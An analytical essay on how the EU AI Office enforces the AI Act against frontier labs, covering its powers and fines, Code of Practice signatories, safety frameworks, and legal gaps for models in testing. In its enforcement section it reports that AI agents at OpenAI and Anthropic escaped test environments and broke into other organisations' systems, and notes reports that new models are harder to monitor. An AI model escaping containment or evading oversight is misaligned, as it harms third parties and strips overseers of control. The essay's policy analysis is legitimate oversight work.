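*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as escalating in three steps. First, the Commission can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the company must provide access, including to source code. Finally, it can order the company to comply, reduce a risk or take the model off the market.

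Before ordering a company to act, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with it. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Binding commitments may change a company's conduct more than a fine would, because they stay in force.

For a small company, the maximum fine is €15 million instead of the usual 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for ignoring an information request or refusing access, but Article 101 of the Act lists both among the breaches that can cost 3 per cent. The limit is based on the previous year's turnover, so a lab that has since tripled its revenue would pay at most 1 per cent of its current revenue.

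The AI Office has few people for this work. In July, a Commission official said it had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wants 38 more staff, if the EU's 2027 budget allows it.

### Who signed, and what they have published

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. TechInformed reported that xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese company is on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that they do.

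The benefit of signing the Code is vague. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send more requests for information to companies that don't sign. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, points out that under the Code's own wording, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The dates below for Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies come from *Indicator Risk Governance*, a November 2025 comparison of safety frameworks by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

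| Lab | Code of Practice | Public safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Signed | Responsible Scaling Policy (since 2023; version 3.0 in February 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) |
| Google | Signed | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |
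| Meta | Refused | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (July 2025) |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba | Not signed | None listed in November 2025 |

Four days after the Code came out, Meta, which rejected it, published the same kind of document as the companies that accepted it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one document for the law and another for their own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It sorts a model's abilities in cyberattack, weapons and loss of control into three tiers. At the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If the risk remains too high after safeguards, OpenAI does not deploy the model. But OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework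 remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic uses its compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law.

Some of the wording in OpenAI's document comes from California's law. The document counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in the law. It also follows the law in defining loss of control partly as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The clearest European contribution is a section on harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's behaviour, for instance in an election.

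### Enforcement since August

Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Foo (2026) of Reuters reported on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The Commission gained its new powers two days after the report.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) adds that makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, had found the Office very cooperative until then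 and took the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The Office then sent the two labs formal requests after judging their voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On October 9, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later in Dublin, she said that AI must stay "under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps.

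By late November the Commission had asked for more information. Its questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So it had not yet ordered either company to give it access to a model for evaluation or to change one.

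That is quick by the Commission's standards. It opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect, but did not fine the company until two years later, in December 2025. At that pace, neither lab would pay a fine before late 2028, and by then both will have replaced the models involved several times.

Borak's report mentions Meta's models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's in the summer's hacking incidents, but reports of the later requests and planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had led companies to expect closer scrutiny if they refused to sign the Code, and of the three only Meta refused. The Commission may be dealing with Meta privately, or it may have a stronger case against the others. But if self-reporting and signing the Code appear to bring an investigation sooner,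 labs will have less reason to do either.

The Commission is looking at the makers of the two best models at the same time. Banning both models would leave firms unable to swap one for the other, so fines or binding commitments are more credible than a ban.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Both labs' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act applies to them. In the legal analysis *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), Zhang Ying explains the difficulty by combining three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is a company that puts a model on the market under its own name, and putting a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a lab has no duty to assess the risks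 of a model it has only tested internally, however capable the model is.

The Commission has several possible answers. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this, since its signatories promise safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. But neither the Code nor the guidelines can create a duty that is not in the Act.

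Another argument rests on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that has broken into another company's computers is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial that someone sets up outside the laboratory, and neither lab meant its agents to leave it.

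A safer route for the Commission is to regulate the models that the labs sell. To release a model, a company must justify to the AI Office its view that the risk of losing control is acceptable. An escape during testing is about the most direct evidence a company can have about that risk. If the company then released the model, or a closely related one, without taking the escape into account, the Commission could fault the released model's risk assessment without having to regulate the test. The exemption hardly helps the lab if the model involved in the escape was already on the market.

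This route does not work for a model that a lab uses only internally. American state law reaches further. California requires large developers to assess the risks of their own internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. OpenAI's framework covers internal models in exactly these cases, in almost the same words as the California law. Zhang adds that development itself now triggers regulation in Illinois, although the main disclosure duties in both states still begin when a company deploys a model.

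If the Commission persuaded OpenAI to commit to stronger containment, people everywhere would benefit, because a lab would be unlikely to build a secure test environment for Europe and keep a less secure one for everyone else.

### Which changes came from EU law

EU law probably caused a change in a lab's practices if the lab did not make it before, labs outside the Code do not make it either, and no other law requires it. If the change also applies outside Europe, the law has had an effect beyond the EU market.

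Among American state laws, California's SB 53 is the main alternative to the AI Act as an explanation for what the labs have done, because it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on safety frameworks and incidents but does not take effect until 2027.

| Change | Earlier practice? | Labs outside the Code? | Required by California? | Outside Europe? | Due to EU law? |
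|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a risk framework | Yes | Yes, Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's section on harmful manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | Not in Meta's 2025 framework | No | Yes | Very likely |
| Anthropic's text watermark | No | The duty does not depend on the Code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model reports to the AI Office | No | Not public | A public report instead | Not public | Yes, but no known effect on the models |
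| Telling the Commission about incidents | No known case | Not public | Reports to the state | – | Probably |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | Not public | Only disclosure of it | Yes | No evidence |
| Stronger containment of test models | Not public | Not public | Partly | Not public | No evidence |

The labs' frameworks show the least EU influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had one before the Code existed, and Meta has one without signing. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. OpenAI published its own in May 2026, five months after that law took effect and about ten weeks before the Commission could impose fines, which suggests slightly more EU influence. But California requires companies to publish their frameworks, while the EU usually accepts confidential ones, so these documents are public mostly because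 of California.

The Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, but California's law doesn't mention it. *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026) reports that critics noticed when OpenAI dropped the subject from its framework in April 2025. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. EU law is the most likely reason OpenAI took the subject up again.

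OpenAI has again listed manipulation as a risk, this time in a legal document. In it, OpenAI sets no risk tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has yet held back or altered a model because of this risk.

Anthropic's watermark is a more tangible change, though it comes from a different part of the Act. Since August 2, companies have had to mark AI-generated text, images and sound so that software can recognise them, with a grace period until December 2 for systems already on sale. Plain text has no place for a hidden label, so a watermark usually works through the choice of words. When several next words would fit, the model slightly favours some of them according to a secret pattern, and a detector checks whether the pattern occurs more often than it would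 by chance. Anthropic built such a mark into its models worldwide and explicitly linked it to the AI Act. Programmers protested because the mark can affect the output.

Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may have done this mainly to save computing power, since serving a separate model in each region takes a lot of it. That would still be an example of the Brussels effect, which arises because a separate European version takes extra resources.

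The watermark is evidence that a dependent market can change what the labs sell. Anthropic changed its product everywhere and stayed in the market, though the change annoyed some customers. But marking text costs little and does nothing to stop a cyberattack or an agent that escapes its overseers. A rule that made a lab give up a release or a large part of its revenue might still lead it to withhold the product, as Apple did with its assistant.

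Outside testing was already common, and KFGO reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model before the Commission could demand it. Labs can also end voluntary access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Unlike the institute, the Commission has the legal power to demand access. It has not been seen to use that power, but both labs can reasonably expect that it might. If they keep giving European evaluators access while refusing the British, that would be good evidence that the law makes a difference.

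It is harder to tell whether the Act prompted the incident briefings. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's events before it could fine them, but the duty to report serious incidents had already applied for a year. Without the Act, they would probably have had little reason to tell the Commission first. They might well have told the public anyway, since the outside organisations whose systems were broken into had noticed or would have to be told.

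The labs' changes to their security may be the most important ones, but they are also the least visible. The Commission has asked both labs how they altered their security after the incidents, and their replies are not public. Even with the replies, the Commission could not easily tell whether a lab strengthened its test environments because of the Act or because its own agents had embarrassed it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three European policy groups raise a more basic problem, which is that the strictest duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.
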